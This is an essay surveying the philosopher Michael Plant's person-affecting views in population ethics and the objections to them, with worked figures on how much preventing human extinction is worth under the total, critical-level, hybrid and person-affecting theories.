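# Michael Plant on person-affecting views and the value of reducing existential risk

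## Why the value of preventing extinction depends on population ethics

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. It bears on how much humanity should do to avoid extinction, because nearly everyone whose existence is at stake does not exist yet. Many members of effective altruism, a research field and social movement that looks for the best ways to help others, consider preventing extinction a top priority. The philosopher Michael Plant holds that this priority depends heavily on one contested theory, the total view, on which creating happy people is good in itself.

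Plant wrote his doctoral thesis on effective altruism, *Doing good badly?*, at Oxford under the philosophers Peter Singer and Hilary Greaves. In 2019 he founded the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by how much happiness they produce, and he also holds a research fellowship at Oxford, according to the institute's *Dr Michael Plant full bio*. In a September 2026 comment on Michael Dickens's *Population ethics is a big deal* (2026), Plant wrote that he had thought a lot about population ethics during his PhD but had not "published anything evaluating the theories". His position therefore has to be gathered from his thesis, a book review, essays, a co-written paper and forum comments.

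Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Existential risk also includes permanent disasters that people survive. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

### The standard argument

The case for prioritizing extinction prevention goes back to a 1984 passage by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Alexandrie and Eden (2023) discuss in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. If only the present generation matters, the step from no deaths to 99% is far worse than the step from 99% to 100%. Parfit thought the second step was worse because it also prevents all later generations from existing, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years.

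Elliott Thornley gives a numerical version of the argument in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*. A donor has $4,500. The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, would use it to save a child who then lives another 70 good years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear danger, would use it to raise the probability that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). If survival leads to 10¹⁷ future lives of 70 good years each, this increase is worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁷ = 10 lives in expectation, or 700 good years. That is more than the 70 years gained by saving the child, so on this argument the donor should choose the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

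Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The future could hold vastly more people than the present.
2. Their lives would, on the whole, be good.
3. Adding good lives makes an outcome better, in proportion to how many there are.
4. Some available action lowers the risk of extinction, if only slightly.

The third premise relies on the total view. The other three are largely about facts and forecasts, and someone could accept them all and still see no reason to prefer a populated future to an empty one. Longtermists have long known this. Beckstead (2013), in a thesis defending the overwhelming importance of the far future, treated population ethics as the source of two of the strongest objections. Popular versions of the argument are less explicit. William MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future* opens with the premise that future people count. In his review, *William MacAskill, What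 We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) replied that MacAskill instead needed the premise that "hypothetical people count".

### The competing theories

On the total view, or totalism, the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing in it. That sum can rise because existing people become happier or because more happy people come to exist, and both kinds of increase count equally.

Against this stands the intuition of neutrality, the thought that making people happy is good but making happy people is neutral. The slogan comes from a 1973 article by the philosopher Jan Narveson. Person-affecting views turn the intuition into a theory by holding that not all possible people count, or at least not in the same way. As Thornley sets them out, they differ over whom to leave aside:

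- Presentism: only people who exist now count.
- Necessitarianism: only necessary people count, meaning those who will exist whatever we choose. Contingent people, who exist only if we choose one way, do not.
- Actualism: only people who do or will exist in the actual world count.

Presentists, necessitarians and actualists disagree about whose welfare counts when a couple is deciding whether to conceive. A presentist counts neither the couple's possible child nor a child whom strangers are certain to have next year. A necessitarian counts the strangers' child but not the couple's. An actualist counts the couple's child only if they have it. This can make actualism awkward as a guide to action, since who counts may depend on the choice it is supposed to guide.

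Plant is sympathetic to necessitarianism, which he described in the comment on Dickens's quiz as "count only sure-to-exist lives". Over long periods the view comes close to presentism. Almost any action on Earth soon changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, so few of the people born long after a decision would have existed either way. The blog post *Person-affecting views may be dominated by possibilities of large future populations* (2019) makes this point in discussing Plant.

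Person-affecting views also differ on whether creating a miserable life is bad. On a symmetric view, the welfare of the extra people does not matter, whether their lives are good or bad. On an asymmetric view, creating a miserable life is bad, although creating a happy one is neutral. Thornley motivates the asymmetry with a case in which Nikita makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of awful lives. If those lives count for nothing, Nikita acts wrongly, which few people can believe. Plant nonetheless leans towards the symmetric view. He told Dickens that if he were fully confident in his view, he would call two populations equally good even if one contained an extra miserable person, though his doubts lead him to prefer the population without that person.

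### What extinction costs on each theory

Suppose, for illustration, that eight billion people are alive, that each has 40 years left, and that every year of life is equally good. If humanity went extinct today, they would lose 320 billion life-years. Suppose also that, without extinction, the population would stay at eight billion for another million years. That would add up to 8,000 trillion life-years, 25,000 times as many as people alive today would lose.

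The table also includes two kinds of theory between totalism and the person-affecting views. A hybrid view gives new lives some weight, here 1%, but less than existing ones. On a critical-level view, a new life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds a threshold. If each future person lives 80 good years and the threshold is worth 8 of them, each new life adds the value of 72 good years. People already alive exist whether or not extinction is prevented, so the threshold does not reduce what they would lose.

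| Theory | Cost of extinction in life-years (rounded) | Multiple of the present loss |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 8,000 trillion | 25,000 |
| Critical level of 8 good years | 7,200 trillion | 22,500 |
| Critical level of 40 good years | 4,000 trillion | 12,500 |
| Hybrid view, new lives at 1% | 80 trillion | 250 |
| Critical level of 80 good years | 320 billion | 1 |
| Only present people count | 320 billion | 1 |

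Necessitarianism gives the same answer as presentism here, since everyone in the million-year future would exist only if humanity survives. Actualism gives no single figure, because these future people are actual only if humanity survives. In that case, their lives weigh heavily in favour of survival; otherwise, only the 320 billion remain.

Extinction is still a serious matter on a person-affecting view, because even the bottom row of the table represents eight billion deaths. *How important is population ethics* (2014) describes a choice between saving 100 million people from malaria for certain and averting a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. With eight billion people alive, averting the war saves 800 million of them in expectation, even without counting future lives, so the theories need not disagree. How small or expensive a risk reduction can be and still take priority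 depends on the theory.

Because of moral uncertainty, MacAskill adopts a low but positive critical level rather than pure totalism. Plant's review says that a low level makes the view practically identical to the total view, while higher levels progressively weaken the case for longtermism, provided that future lives would generally be good. The critical-level rows in the illustration support this. A critical level of 8 years removes only a tenth of the future's value, and a level of 80 years removes all of it. Above 80, each new life counts as a loss, so a long future of such lives would be worse than none. Defenders of a critical level therefore have to say roughly where it lies before anyone can tell what it implies about extinction.

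### Whether rejecting totalism removes the priority

Rejecting the total view is not by itself enough to avoid longtermism. In the hybrid row, the value of a new life is cut by 99%, but the future is still worth 250 times as much as the present.

Richard Yetter Chappell (2024), in *QB*, defends a view of this kind. Chappell thinks totalism is wrong about a drowning child, because resolving to have an extra child yourself is no substitute for saving the drowning one. But Chappell also finds it bleak to hold that a utopia is no better than a barren rock. Chappell proposes that we have strong person-directed reasons to care about people who exist independently of our choice, and weaker impersonal reasons to bring further good lives into being, though enough weak reasons can add up to a very strong one. In another forum essay, *Saving lives vs creating lives*, Chappell calls it "simply a mistake"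 to think that longtermism depends on totalism.

A reader of that essay proposed measuring the strength of the weaker reasons with a coefficient from 0, where creating a life has no value, to 1, where it is as good as saving one. Chappell replied that around 0.5 seemed most comfortable, but that he was very uncertain and found values from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible. At 0.2, the future in the illustration is worth 5,000 times the present loss. The two would be equal if the coefficient were 1/25,000.

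This result has two limits. First, it depends on the length of the future as much as on the weight given to future lives. At a weight of 1%, a population of eight billion must last 4,000 years before its lives matter as much as the remaining years of people now alive, so someone who expects humanity to die out within a few centuries anyway could accept that weight and give no special priority to the future. Second, the result fails if the weight is exactly zero, which is what a person-affecting view of Plant's kind assigns to contingent lives. Chappell's view is no compromise from that standpoint, because it grants that creating a happy life has some value, which is the point in dispute. Whether creating a happy life has any value therefore matters much more for extinction than exactly how much.

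### Whether the total view is enough

Gustav Alexandrie of Oxford and the economist Maya Eden argue that even a totalist cannot take the priority of preventing extinction for granted. Their working paper, the one that discusses Parfit's comparison, became a chapter of the collection *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025. They grant that value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, and that most of those lives lie in the far future. But they question the demographic claim that money spent on preventing extinction raises the long-run population more than money spent on anything else. As Alexandrie stresses in a summary of the chapter, that claim holds only if the population recovers, at least in part, from catastrophes short of extinction.

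Their measure divides the percentage of all present and future lives lost in a catastrophe by the percentage of present lives lost. For extinction, this ratio is 100/100, or 1. Suppose a catastrophe kills 10% of people. If the population later recovers, the long-run loss is below 10% and the ratio is below 1, so extinction is the better target for prevention. If the population stays 10% smaller forever, the ratio is 1 and extinction has no special status.

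The ratio tracks cost-effectiveness because Alexandrie and Eden assume that policymakers care only about the number of present lives and divide their budget so that the last dollar spent on each risk does equal good. Let *U* be the number of present lives and *W* the number of present and future lives, each as a share of what it would be without a catastrophe. If a small donor cares about *W*, the benefit of giving a dollar to reduce risk *i* is then proportional to (*Wᵢ* − *W₀*)/(*Uᵢ* − *U₀*), where the subscript 0 marks the case without a catastrophe.

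Whether populations recover depends on why people have children, and Alexandrie and Eden compare three models. If social norms fix family size, a population that falls by half stays at half the size it would otherwise have been, and the ratio is 1. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so survivors have more land each, grow richer and have more children until the gap closes. Only this model clearly supports recovery, but it fits modern fertility badly, since birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen. Its conditions might return if evolution favours large families, or if growth driven by artificial intelligence runs into limits of energy or land. In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic account of modern fertility, scarce labour raises wages. Higher wages make children more affordable, but they also mean that parents lose more income when they take time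 away from work. With standard parameter values, a shock that kills more than about 13% of people reduces the long-run population by an even larger proportion. Alexandrie and Eden caution against treating this calibration as evidence of more than a possibility.

A more robust result concerns disasters that destroy people and capital together. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and wrecks half the factories, houses and machines. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages do not change, and neither does the number of children people choose to have. The population therefore stays 50% smaller indefinitely. On a totalist view, preventing such a war then ranks equally with preventing extinction. This reasoning assumes that a smaller humanity would be just as productive per person, and the paper acknowledges that population size may affect technological progress.

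Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and supplying that person with an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. By the same logic, if the resulting increase in population were permanent and proportional, $100 spent this way would add about 2.75 × 10¹¹ future lives, roughly a thousand times an existing estimate for $100 spent on biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden do not ask readers to accept this figure, which depends on the Barro-Becker model holding forever.

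The assumption about governments seems the weakest part of the framework. If states spend too little on preventing extinction even for the sake of their own citizens, cheap opportunities to reduce the risk remain, and the ratio understates their value. In any case, the challenge concerns whether extinction is unique, not how large the loss would be. A totalist can accept all of it and still think extinction 25,000 times worse than the deaths alone would make it, but needs a further argument for putting extinction ahead of other events with lasting effects. *Beyond Existential Risk* extends the list of such events beyond changes in population to include the locking in of values, institutions and distributions of power, which might happen in the coming century.

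## Plant's case for person-affecting views, and the objections

In his thesis, *Doing good badly?*, Plant asks what would follow if a given moral theory were true. He leaves open which theory is true, so he does not argue for a person-affecting view. In a typical chapter, on overpopulation, he considers two common beliefs, that saving lives is good and that fewer births would be good on a crowded planet. He argues that these are hard to combine on the total view, because saving a life and preventing a birth change the population size in opposite directions. If an extra person makes others worse off by more than that person gains, saving lives is probably bad too. On a person-affecting view, the happiness an unconceived child misses does not count, so the beliefs are much easier to combine.

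### An argument from two premises

Plant gave his reasons for favouring a person-affecting view in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post about mental health as a cause. The argument is short:

1. One outcome can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for someone.
2. For a person, existing is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as never existing.
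3. So creating a life is incomparable in value with not creating it.

Philosophers call the first premise the person-affecting restriction. Plant supports the second, which Thornley calls Existence Anticomparativism, with an analogy. It makes no sense to say that the Eiffel Tower is taller than nothing, because "nothing" has no height, not even a height of zero. Similarly, someone who never exists has no level of wellbeing to compare with anything.

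Calling existence and non-existence incomparable has different implications from calling them equally good. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child whose life is worth 50, or the same child with a life worth 60. The life worth 60 is better than the life worth 50 because it is better for the child. If having no child were exactly as good as having the child at 50, then having the child at 60 would be better than having no child, so creating a happy person would be an improvement. Incomparability avoids this result, since having no child can be incomparable with both lives even though one is better than the other. The philosopher John Broome developed arguments of this kind against neutrality, and Dickens drew on them for his quiz.

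The two premises do not quite yield the conclusion. They imply that creating a happy child makes the outcome neither better nor worse, provided that nobody else gains or loses, but the two outcomes could still be equally good. To conclude that they are incomparable, Plant also has to assume that outcomes can be equally good overall only if everyone involved can compare them.

The first premise is very plausible when the same people exist either way, but much less so when the choice affects who exists. Thornley describes a case in which everyone now alive will have a wonderful life, but no later generations will exist unless you endure the small pain of scratching your finger. Scratching is worse for you and, given the second premise, better for nobody, so it cannot improve the outcome, however many wonderful lives would follow. Preventing extinction in this case requires almost no sacrifice,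 and it is hard to believe that doing so would not improve the outcome.

The usual argument for the second premise is that if existing were better for a person, never existing would be worse for them, but nothing can be worse for someone who does not exist. Thornley notes that Hilary Greaves, one of Plant's supervisors, and John Cusbert think this argument fails. Even if it succeeds, a parallel argument shows that existing cannot be worse for a person either. Together with the first premise, that means creating someone in constant agony is no worse than creating nobody. A reader of Plant's comment also worried that the same reasoning would make death harmless, since the dead have no wellbeing to compare either.

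### Hypothetical people and the non-identity problem

Plant returned to the subject in his review of MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*. MacAskill's case for longtermism starts from three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. To support the first, he borrows Parfit's example of a hiker who might leave broken glass on a path. The hiker should care about the child who could step on it, whether that happens next week or in a hundred years.

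Plant agrees that it doesn't matter when a person lives. If a particular child is going to exist, that child counts like anyone alive today. But unlike people on the other side of the world, almost everyone in the far future is contingent (Plant's word is "hypothetical"). Plant asks whether anyone could harm James Bond, though he grants that Bond is fictional, not hypothetical. That difference weakens the comparison a good deal, because Bond can never feel anything, while a hypothetical person, once created, would be as real as the rest of us. Plant's point about the glass example is stronger, since it persuades readers partly by making them picture a definite child.

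Plant objects to the third premise by appealing to the non-identity problem. Most acts affecting the far future change who exists, so they make no particular future person better or worse off. Suppose a policy causes Bob to exist instead of Angela. The policy is not better for Angela, who never exists, and on Plant's view existence is not better for Bob. So we cannot make the lives of people in the far future go better, only replace those people with others.

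MacAskill can answer that if Bob would be happier than Angela, the world is better even though nobody in it is better off. But that answer relies on the total view, which MacAskill defends in about four pages. Plant objects that MacAskill, writing for general readers, calls his premises simple and uncontroversial when one of them needs a theory that many philosophers reject. MacAskill also mentions a public statement in which 29 philosophers declined to treat one notorious implication of the total view as decisive against it, and Plant adds that this might suggest a consensus that does not exist. This is a fair criticism of the presentation, but it leaves open whether the total view is true.

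Jack Malde, a longtermist who writes about economics and ethics, replied on the forum that the non-identity problem is at least as much a problem for Plant. Malde gave two examples. In the first, people emit so much carbon dioxide that the Earth becomes much less pleasant for later generations. In the second, a government scatters millions of landmines set to go off in 200 years, killing and maiming people and leaving children without parents. Both policies change who is born, so neither makes any particular person in the distant future worse off. On Plant's premises, the harm to those people does not make either outcome worse.

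Plant replied that he had written a review for philosophers, limited to 1,500 words, to give the other side of a one-sided book. He pointed to an encyclopedia entry on the non-identity problem but did not say what he thought of the landmine case. A defender of his view could say that the victims count fully once they exist, so people alive at that time ought to clear the mines. They could also say that laying mines violates rights even if it makes no outcome worse. The rights reply seems less promising for emissions, because it is harder to say whose rights any one emitter violates.

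Another option is what Thornley calls a wide person-affecting view. Suppose we can create either a healthy person with a life worth 100 or a different, unhealthy person with a life worth 1. A wide view treats the two as counterparts, almost as if they were one person, and so requires us to create the healthy one. That would explain why careless emissions are bad. But given the second premise, creating the healthy person is not better for anyone, so a wide view conflicts with the first premise.

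Malde also doubted that many philosophers accept neutrality. He could name only Frick, Narveson and Roberts as supporters, against a much longer list of opponents. Plant replied that, in his experience of seminars, a large minority support person-affecting views, and that these views are far more popular than totalism. He named several more sympathizers, but said that the number of philosophers who hold a view doesn't settle whether it is right.

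Caviola et al. (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, found that lay people thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, contrary to neutrality. Stijn Bruers, an evaluator quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, had only weak confidence in this result. He expected answers to depend on which populations people could choose between, and thought reflection might push some people towards an asymmetric view. So the survey is a reason not to treat neutrality as common sense, but it does little to settle whether neutrality is correct.

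In the same exchange, Plant said that neutrality weakens the case for longtermism but does not eliminate it. He called it a severe challenge in practice because longtermists mostly try to prevent extinction so that many happy generations can exist. Malde disagreed about the severity, since longtermists also want to prevent bad futures in which people survive.

### Lives of agony

Malde's other objection was that hardly anyone would think it neutral to create a person certain to suffer immense agony for life. Plant could reply by appealing to the doubts he mentioned to Dickens. On his own view, creating a miserable person is neutral, but he gives some credence to views on which possible people count, and that is enough to decide against creating the person.

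This only partly meets the objection. Plant reaches the right choice, but his favoured theory does not provide the reason for it. If a life of agony is bad because of what it is like for the person living it, a theory that cannot account for this without its rivals is incomplete. The tie-break also no longer applies if preventing the miserable life makes existing people even slightly worse off. The two options are then not tied on the person-affecting view, and the answer depends on how much weight the other theories get.

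The same reasoning applies to happy lives. A small credence in the total view would break a tie in favour of adding a happy person, so if preventing extinction made existing people no worse off, Plant would have a reason to do it for the sake of future generations as well. How far this reason extends to cases where prevention would make existing people worse off depends on the theory of moral uncertainty.

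### Steps towards the repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view is Parfit's repugnant conclusion. For any population of very happy people, the total view implies that some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better, because enough small amounts of wellbeing add up to more than any fixed sum.

Parfit also showed that one can arrive there by steps that look harmless. Dickens's quiz takes people through a version of these steps, which the following numbers illustrate:

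| World | Wellbeing of each of the 100 original people | Wellbeing of each of 100 extra people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | do not exist | 10,000 |
| A+ | 101 | 40 | 14,100 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 15,000 |

Moving from A to A+ helps everyone in A and adds people with decent lives. Moving from A+ to B keeps the same people, raises total wellbeing and removes the inequality. If both moves are improvements, B seems to be better than A. Repeating these moves leads to ever larger and less happy populations, and eventually to Z, where life is barely worth living.

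Plant objects when the quiz asks people to repeat the moves. He accepts raising total wellbeing when the population stays the same, but he argues that moving to a larger, less happy population creates new people, which has no value, and makes existing people worse off, which is bad. Dickens replied that the new people are already added in the move from A to A+, which the quiz asks about separately.

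Dickens's reply identifies the real problem with Plant's position, which is that it violates transitivity, the principle that if one thing is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Suppose we compare the worlds two at a time and count only the people who exist in both. A+ is better than A, because the original people gain 1 each. B is better than A+, because the total for the same 200 people is higher. Yet A is better than B, because the original people are 25 better off in A. Plant seems prepared for this. He told Dickens that he wanted to answer the quiz's questions about transitivity with "it depends on the details", especially whether the worlds contain the same people. Dickens pointed out that this amounts to saying that betterness is not always transitive.

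Plant could avoid the circle by considering all three worlds together. Only the original people exist in all three, so A+ comes first, A second and B last. But then B is worse than A+ when A is also available and better when A is not. Plant acknowledges that every theory in this area has some implausible consequence, citing the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's proof that several attractive assumptions about population cannot all be true.

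### Helping the present or the future

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, turns this kind of difficulty into a series of proofs against people who reject longtermism on moral grounds, and names Plant's review as an example. The basic choice is between giving present people great lives and future people okay ones, or the reverse. Because of the non-identity problem, the future people are different in each case. Here 1 stands for a great life, 0 for an okay life that is still worth living, and a dash for someone who does not exist:

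| Outcome | Pia | Quinn | Rosa | Sam | Tess | Uma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the present | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Help the future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 | – |
| Third outcome | – | 1 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

Helping the present is better for Pia, the only present person, and, on Plant's premises, worse for nobody. In one argument against preferring to help the present, Wilkinson assumes that it does not matter who has which level of wellbeing. On that assumption, helping the future is as good as an outcome in which Pia and Quinn have great lives and Rosa has an okay one. That outcome is better than helping the present, since Quinn gains and nobody loses, so helping the future is better too. Plant would reject the assumption, because on his view it matters a great deal who gets the wellbeing.

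Another argument, which uses the third outcome, does not need that assumption and so is harder to answer. Each pair of outcomes has exactly one person in common. Pia is better off if we help the present than if we help the future. Sam is better off if we help the future than in the third outcome. Quinn is better off in the third outcome than if we help the present. If we rank each pair by what is better for the person they share, the ranking is again circular. Wilkinson also shows that calling all three outcomes equally good does not help. If they were equally good, making Rosa's life great as well would make helping the present better than the third outcome, even though Quinn, the only person in both, would be worse off.

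Plant has two responses left. He can reject transitivity, as his quiz comment suggests, or say that some outcomes with equal numbers of people are incomparable, as his earlier argument suggests. If he chooses incomparability, he cannot say that a future of 100 great lives is better than a future of 100 different, merely okay ones. Wilkinson suspects that accepting implications like these is worse than accepting longtermism.

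Wilkinson then adds risk to the argument. Suppose helping the future for certain is better than helping the present. It also seems reasonable to accept a tiny reduction in the chance of success in return for an enormous improvement in what success would bring. Repeating that trade many times leads to a prospect with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a better future, which is still better than a certain benefit for everyone alive. Anyone who refuses one of these trades has to say that at some point no gain, however large, is worth a tiny reduction in probability.

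The results are less relevant to extinction than to improving the future. Wilkinson extends them to cases in which the better future also has more people, by assuming that adding one extremely well-off person cannot spoil a change that is otherwise an improvement. But both options in these comparisons still contain future people. If one option contains none, there is no existing improvement to add people to, and the proofs do not work. Plant could therefore accept that a great future is better than a mediocre one and still deny that it is better than no future people.

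### People who divide

Thornley tries to show that person-affecting views have no real advantage over the total view. In Thornley's thought experiment, surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. If they leave Anna alone, her life will be worth 80. If they operate, her life before the operation will be worth 70, and the lives of the two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, will be worth 100 each.

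Anyone who holds a person-affecting view has to decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra people. If they are, their wellbeing gives us no reason to operate, and the operation looks bad because Anna gets 70 instead of 80. But if only Lefty survived, most of us would say that Anna had survived and gained a great deal. It is hard to see how Righty surviving too could turn this gain into a loss. Treating them as extra people then means rejecting what is best for Anna, even though person-affecting views are supposed to be about what is good for people.

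Counting Lefty and Righty at half weight does not solve the problem. Suppose Anna has 10 before the operation and each successor has 60. The total is then 70 (10 + 30 + 30), below the 80 Anna gets without surgery. But Anna seems better off with surgery than without it if the successors have 90 and 10, and even better off if they have 60 each.

If Lefty and Righty are not extra, dividing people counts as benefiting them, and the problems of the total view return. Happy people should keep dividing until the world contains a vast number of lives barely worth living. If humans reproduced by dividing, the present generation could also have to give up nearly everything good in their lives for a tiny increase in the chance of a long future. With eight billion people alive and 10¹⁷ possible future lives, an increase of about 8 in 100 million would be enough to require this sacrifice (Thornley's paper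 gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake).

The argument is strongest against people who adopt a person-affecting view to avoid the repugnant conclusion or extreme sacrifices. Plant's forum argument starts instead from the idea that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. He could accept the strange results about division by arguing that Anna benefits, and that we can't say the same of a stranger who would otherwise never exist. Thornley considers this reply and does not find it convincing, but admits to having no argument about the sacrifice case except that it still seems implausible.

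### Other routes to neutrality

In his review, Plant cites Johann Frick and Melinda Roberts as philosophers who think neutrality is roughly correct. Both defend the asymmetry between miserable and happy lives, so neither shares the symmetric view Plant leans towards.

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, blames earlier failures on the assumption that wellbeing is something to promote, and proposes instead that our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional on their existence. The dissertation behind the paper, *Making people happy, not making happy people* (Frick, 2014), compares this with promising. You have a reason to keep a promise you make and a reason not to make one you will break, but no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Frick intends the theory to handle the non-identity problem as well, which would help with Malde's cases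 of emissions and landmines.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find this account more plausible than its predecessors. But Aaron (2022) argues that the comparison with promises fails, and that even if we should help people for their own sake, it does not follow that we have no reason to create happy people. *Against conditional beneficence* says many philosophers consider Frick's paper the best existing defence of the asymmetry, though it argues that Frick uses one term for two different distinctions.

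Roberts holds that everyone matters, including people who never exist, but that a person's loss matters only if it occurs in a world where that person exists. Missing out on a happy life by never existing therefore has no weight, while the loss a miserable person suffers by existing has full weight. This handles the life of agony without a tie-break. But as Thornley notes, Roberts reaches this result by denying Plant's second premise, since on this view existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing.

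In *Modal Ethics Part I*, Roberts (2016) argues that many of the troubling cases in the non-identity problem can be solved without giving up the person-affecting intuition, and that in some of the remaining cases the act is not clearly wrong. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) argues that the philosopher Jeff McMahan's explanation of why human extinction would be so bad is missing a critical step.

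Frick's and Roberts's theories both imply that the happiness of people who will never exist gives us no reason to prevent extinction. So someone who rejects Plant's two-premise argument because of the life of agony could still agree with him about happy future lives, but would have to give up the symmetric view.

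## What person-affecting views still count: present deaths, longer lives and bad futures

### The deaths of people alive today

Even if the happiness of future generations gives us no reason to prevent extinction, the deaths of everyone now alive might. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), the physician Gregory Lewis estimated how cost-effective prevention would be if only those deaths counted. The world then had 7.6 billion people, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so Lewis put the average loss at 32.5 years of life and the total at 247 billion. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or 1 in 10,000 each year, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and cuts this risk by a hundredth.

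Lewis's model gave a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year, ranging from $1,500 to $26,000. He concluded that preventing extinction was probably not the best buy on a person-affecting view, but that it compared well with what rich countries pay for additional healthcare. Bed nets are far cheaper, at about $64 per life-year on Thornley's figures of $4,500 to save a child who lives another 70 years.

If Lewis's inputs are treated as certain, a year's spending reduces the risk by one in a million and saves 247,000 life-years in expectation, at a lower cost of about $4,000 each. The mean is higher because Lewis treated the inputs as uncertain, and cases where the money achieves little push up the average cost. For example, if the project were equally likely to save 50% fewer or 50% more life-years than expected, each would cost about $8,100 or $2,700, an average of $5,400. But a donor who wants to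 save as many life-years as possible should divide the total cost by the expected number saved. Lewis put that number at around 330,000, so each life-year would cost about $3,000, still nearly 50 times as much as with bed nets.

The level of risk matters much more than these details. In the comments on the forum version of *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, one reader recalled a calculation from the year before. It assumed a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of research would reduce that chance from 10% to 9.9%. With eight billion people, this comes to $125 per life saved, though the reader was not quite so optimistic. Another reader had worked on a model with a 7% risk by 2050, which gave a cost of about £2 per year of healthy life, but now thought the true cost was at least 10 to 100 times higher.

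The table shows how the cost varies if extinction is imminent and eight billion people would each lose 40 years:

| Risk of extinction | Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | $3,100 |
| 1% | 1% | $31 |
| 10% | 1% | $3 |
| 10% | 0.01% | $310 |

To match bed nets, $1 billion would have to reduce existential risk by about 1 in 20,000 in absolute terms. Two people who both count only the present generation could easily disagree about whether that is feasible, and their cost estimates could differ a thousandfold even if they agreed about population ethics.

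Prevention is worth less on presentism the further away the danger is, because fewer of the people who count will still be alive. Lewis suggests that a necessitarian could give weight to more distant dangers, since a bomb with a 1,000-year timer would still kill people who were going to exist anyway. But a reader pointed out that hardly any of the victims would be necessary people, because they have yet to be conceived. Work against extinction also helps prevent smaller disasters, such as an engineered pandemic that kills 100 million people. Another reader thought this might make the work ten times as valuable.

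### Whether death is bad for the person who dies

Lewis assumes that early death is bad for people because it deprives them of further years of life. Plant may not accept this. In the forum discussion where he gave his two-premise argument, he said he found Epicureanism about death, the view that death is not bad for the person who dies, "rather plausible".

Plant was answering a reader who worried that his second premise would make death harmless. Suppose two people are stranded on a desert island with plenty of food and no hope of rescue. If one kills the other and nobody else is affected, the premise seems to imply that the victim was not harmed.

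Plant replied, correctly, that who counts and how bad death is for them are separate questions. A person killed at 30 exists in both outcomes but lives longer in one, so we can compare the two lives. We cannot make that comparison for someone who exists in only one outcome. Someone can therefore accept Plant's argument about creating people and still think that death is a great harm. Plant's sympathy for Epicureanism is an additional commitment, and he did not give his reasons for it.

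He explained why an Epicurean can condemn murder. Most of us think it is as wrong to murder someone with a month to live as someone with ten years, which suggests that the wrongness doesn't depend on how much life the victim loses. That may be true of murder, but the argument doesn't cover deaths that nobody causes. A fatal illness seems much worse for a 20-year-old than for a 95-year-old, and a duty not to kill cannot explain the difference.

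On the ordinary view of death, the costs in the table still hold. On the Epicurean view, only the fear, pain and illness before death count, along with the grief and hardship of any survivors. A slow pandemic would still be terrible on this view, but a sudden, painless extinction would be bad for nobody and so, by Plant's first premise, would not make the outcome worse. That conclusion is much harder to believe than neutrality about creating happy people.

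Epicureanism also removes most of the value of bed nets. The main alternative to preventing extinction would then be a charity that makes people's lives happier, for example by treating depression, rather than longer.

### Long lives, distant aliens and copied minds

In his thesis, Plant suggested that if the wellbeing of future beings does not count, we should focus on near-term effects on long-lived creatures that already exist, such as humans and dogs. In 2019 Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI and the long-term future, replied that this view relies on a doubtful factual assumption. He described three ways in which the stakes for necessary people could be astronomical. Even if each is unlikely, together they could account for most of the good we can expect to do for such people.

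The first is life extension, since some people alive today might survive until technology can keep them alive for an extremely long time. Suppose there is a 1% chance that everyone alive will live for a million years. That adds 10,000 years to each person's life expectancy, 250 times the 40 years in the earlier illustration. Extinction would deprive existing people of that chance, so preventing extinction becomes far more important, even if future generations don't count.

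The second involves aliens. Nothing we do can affect a distant galaxy before light from Earth could get there, so the aliens alive when our influence first arrives are necessary people, who will exist whatever we do. Soon afterwards, even stray radiation from Earth may change which aliens are born, so only those already alive continue to count. If they live for centuries or longer, our descendants might have time to send messages or ships that help them. Our descendants would then matter as a means of helping aliens, but not for their own happiness. But they might also fight the aliens or take resources the aliens would have used, so it is unclear whether human survival would be good for the aliens.

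The third possibility is the copying of minds. If a person's mind could continue in many copies, and each copy counted as the original person, the number of necessary people could grow without limit. If copying a person counts as that person's death, copying changes little. Which view is right depends on the question about identity that Thornley raises with Lefty and Righty.

Life extension needs the fewest unusual assumptions, but it is also the case Plant can answer most directly with Epicureanism. If a longer life is not better for the person who lives it, a million extra years are not a benefit. This reply doesn't work for the aliens, because making their lives happier would benefit them while they are alive. Plant would need to argue that we have no idea how to help them, or that such remote possibilities should not guide our choices.

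### When to launch superintelligence

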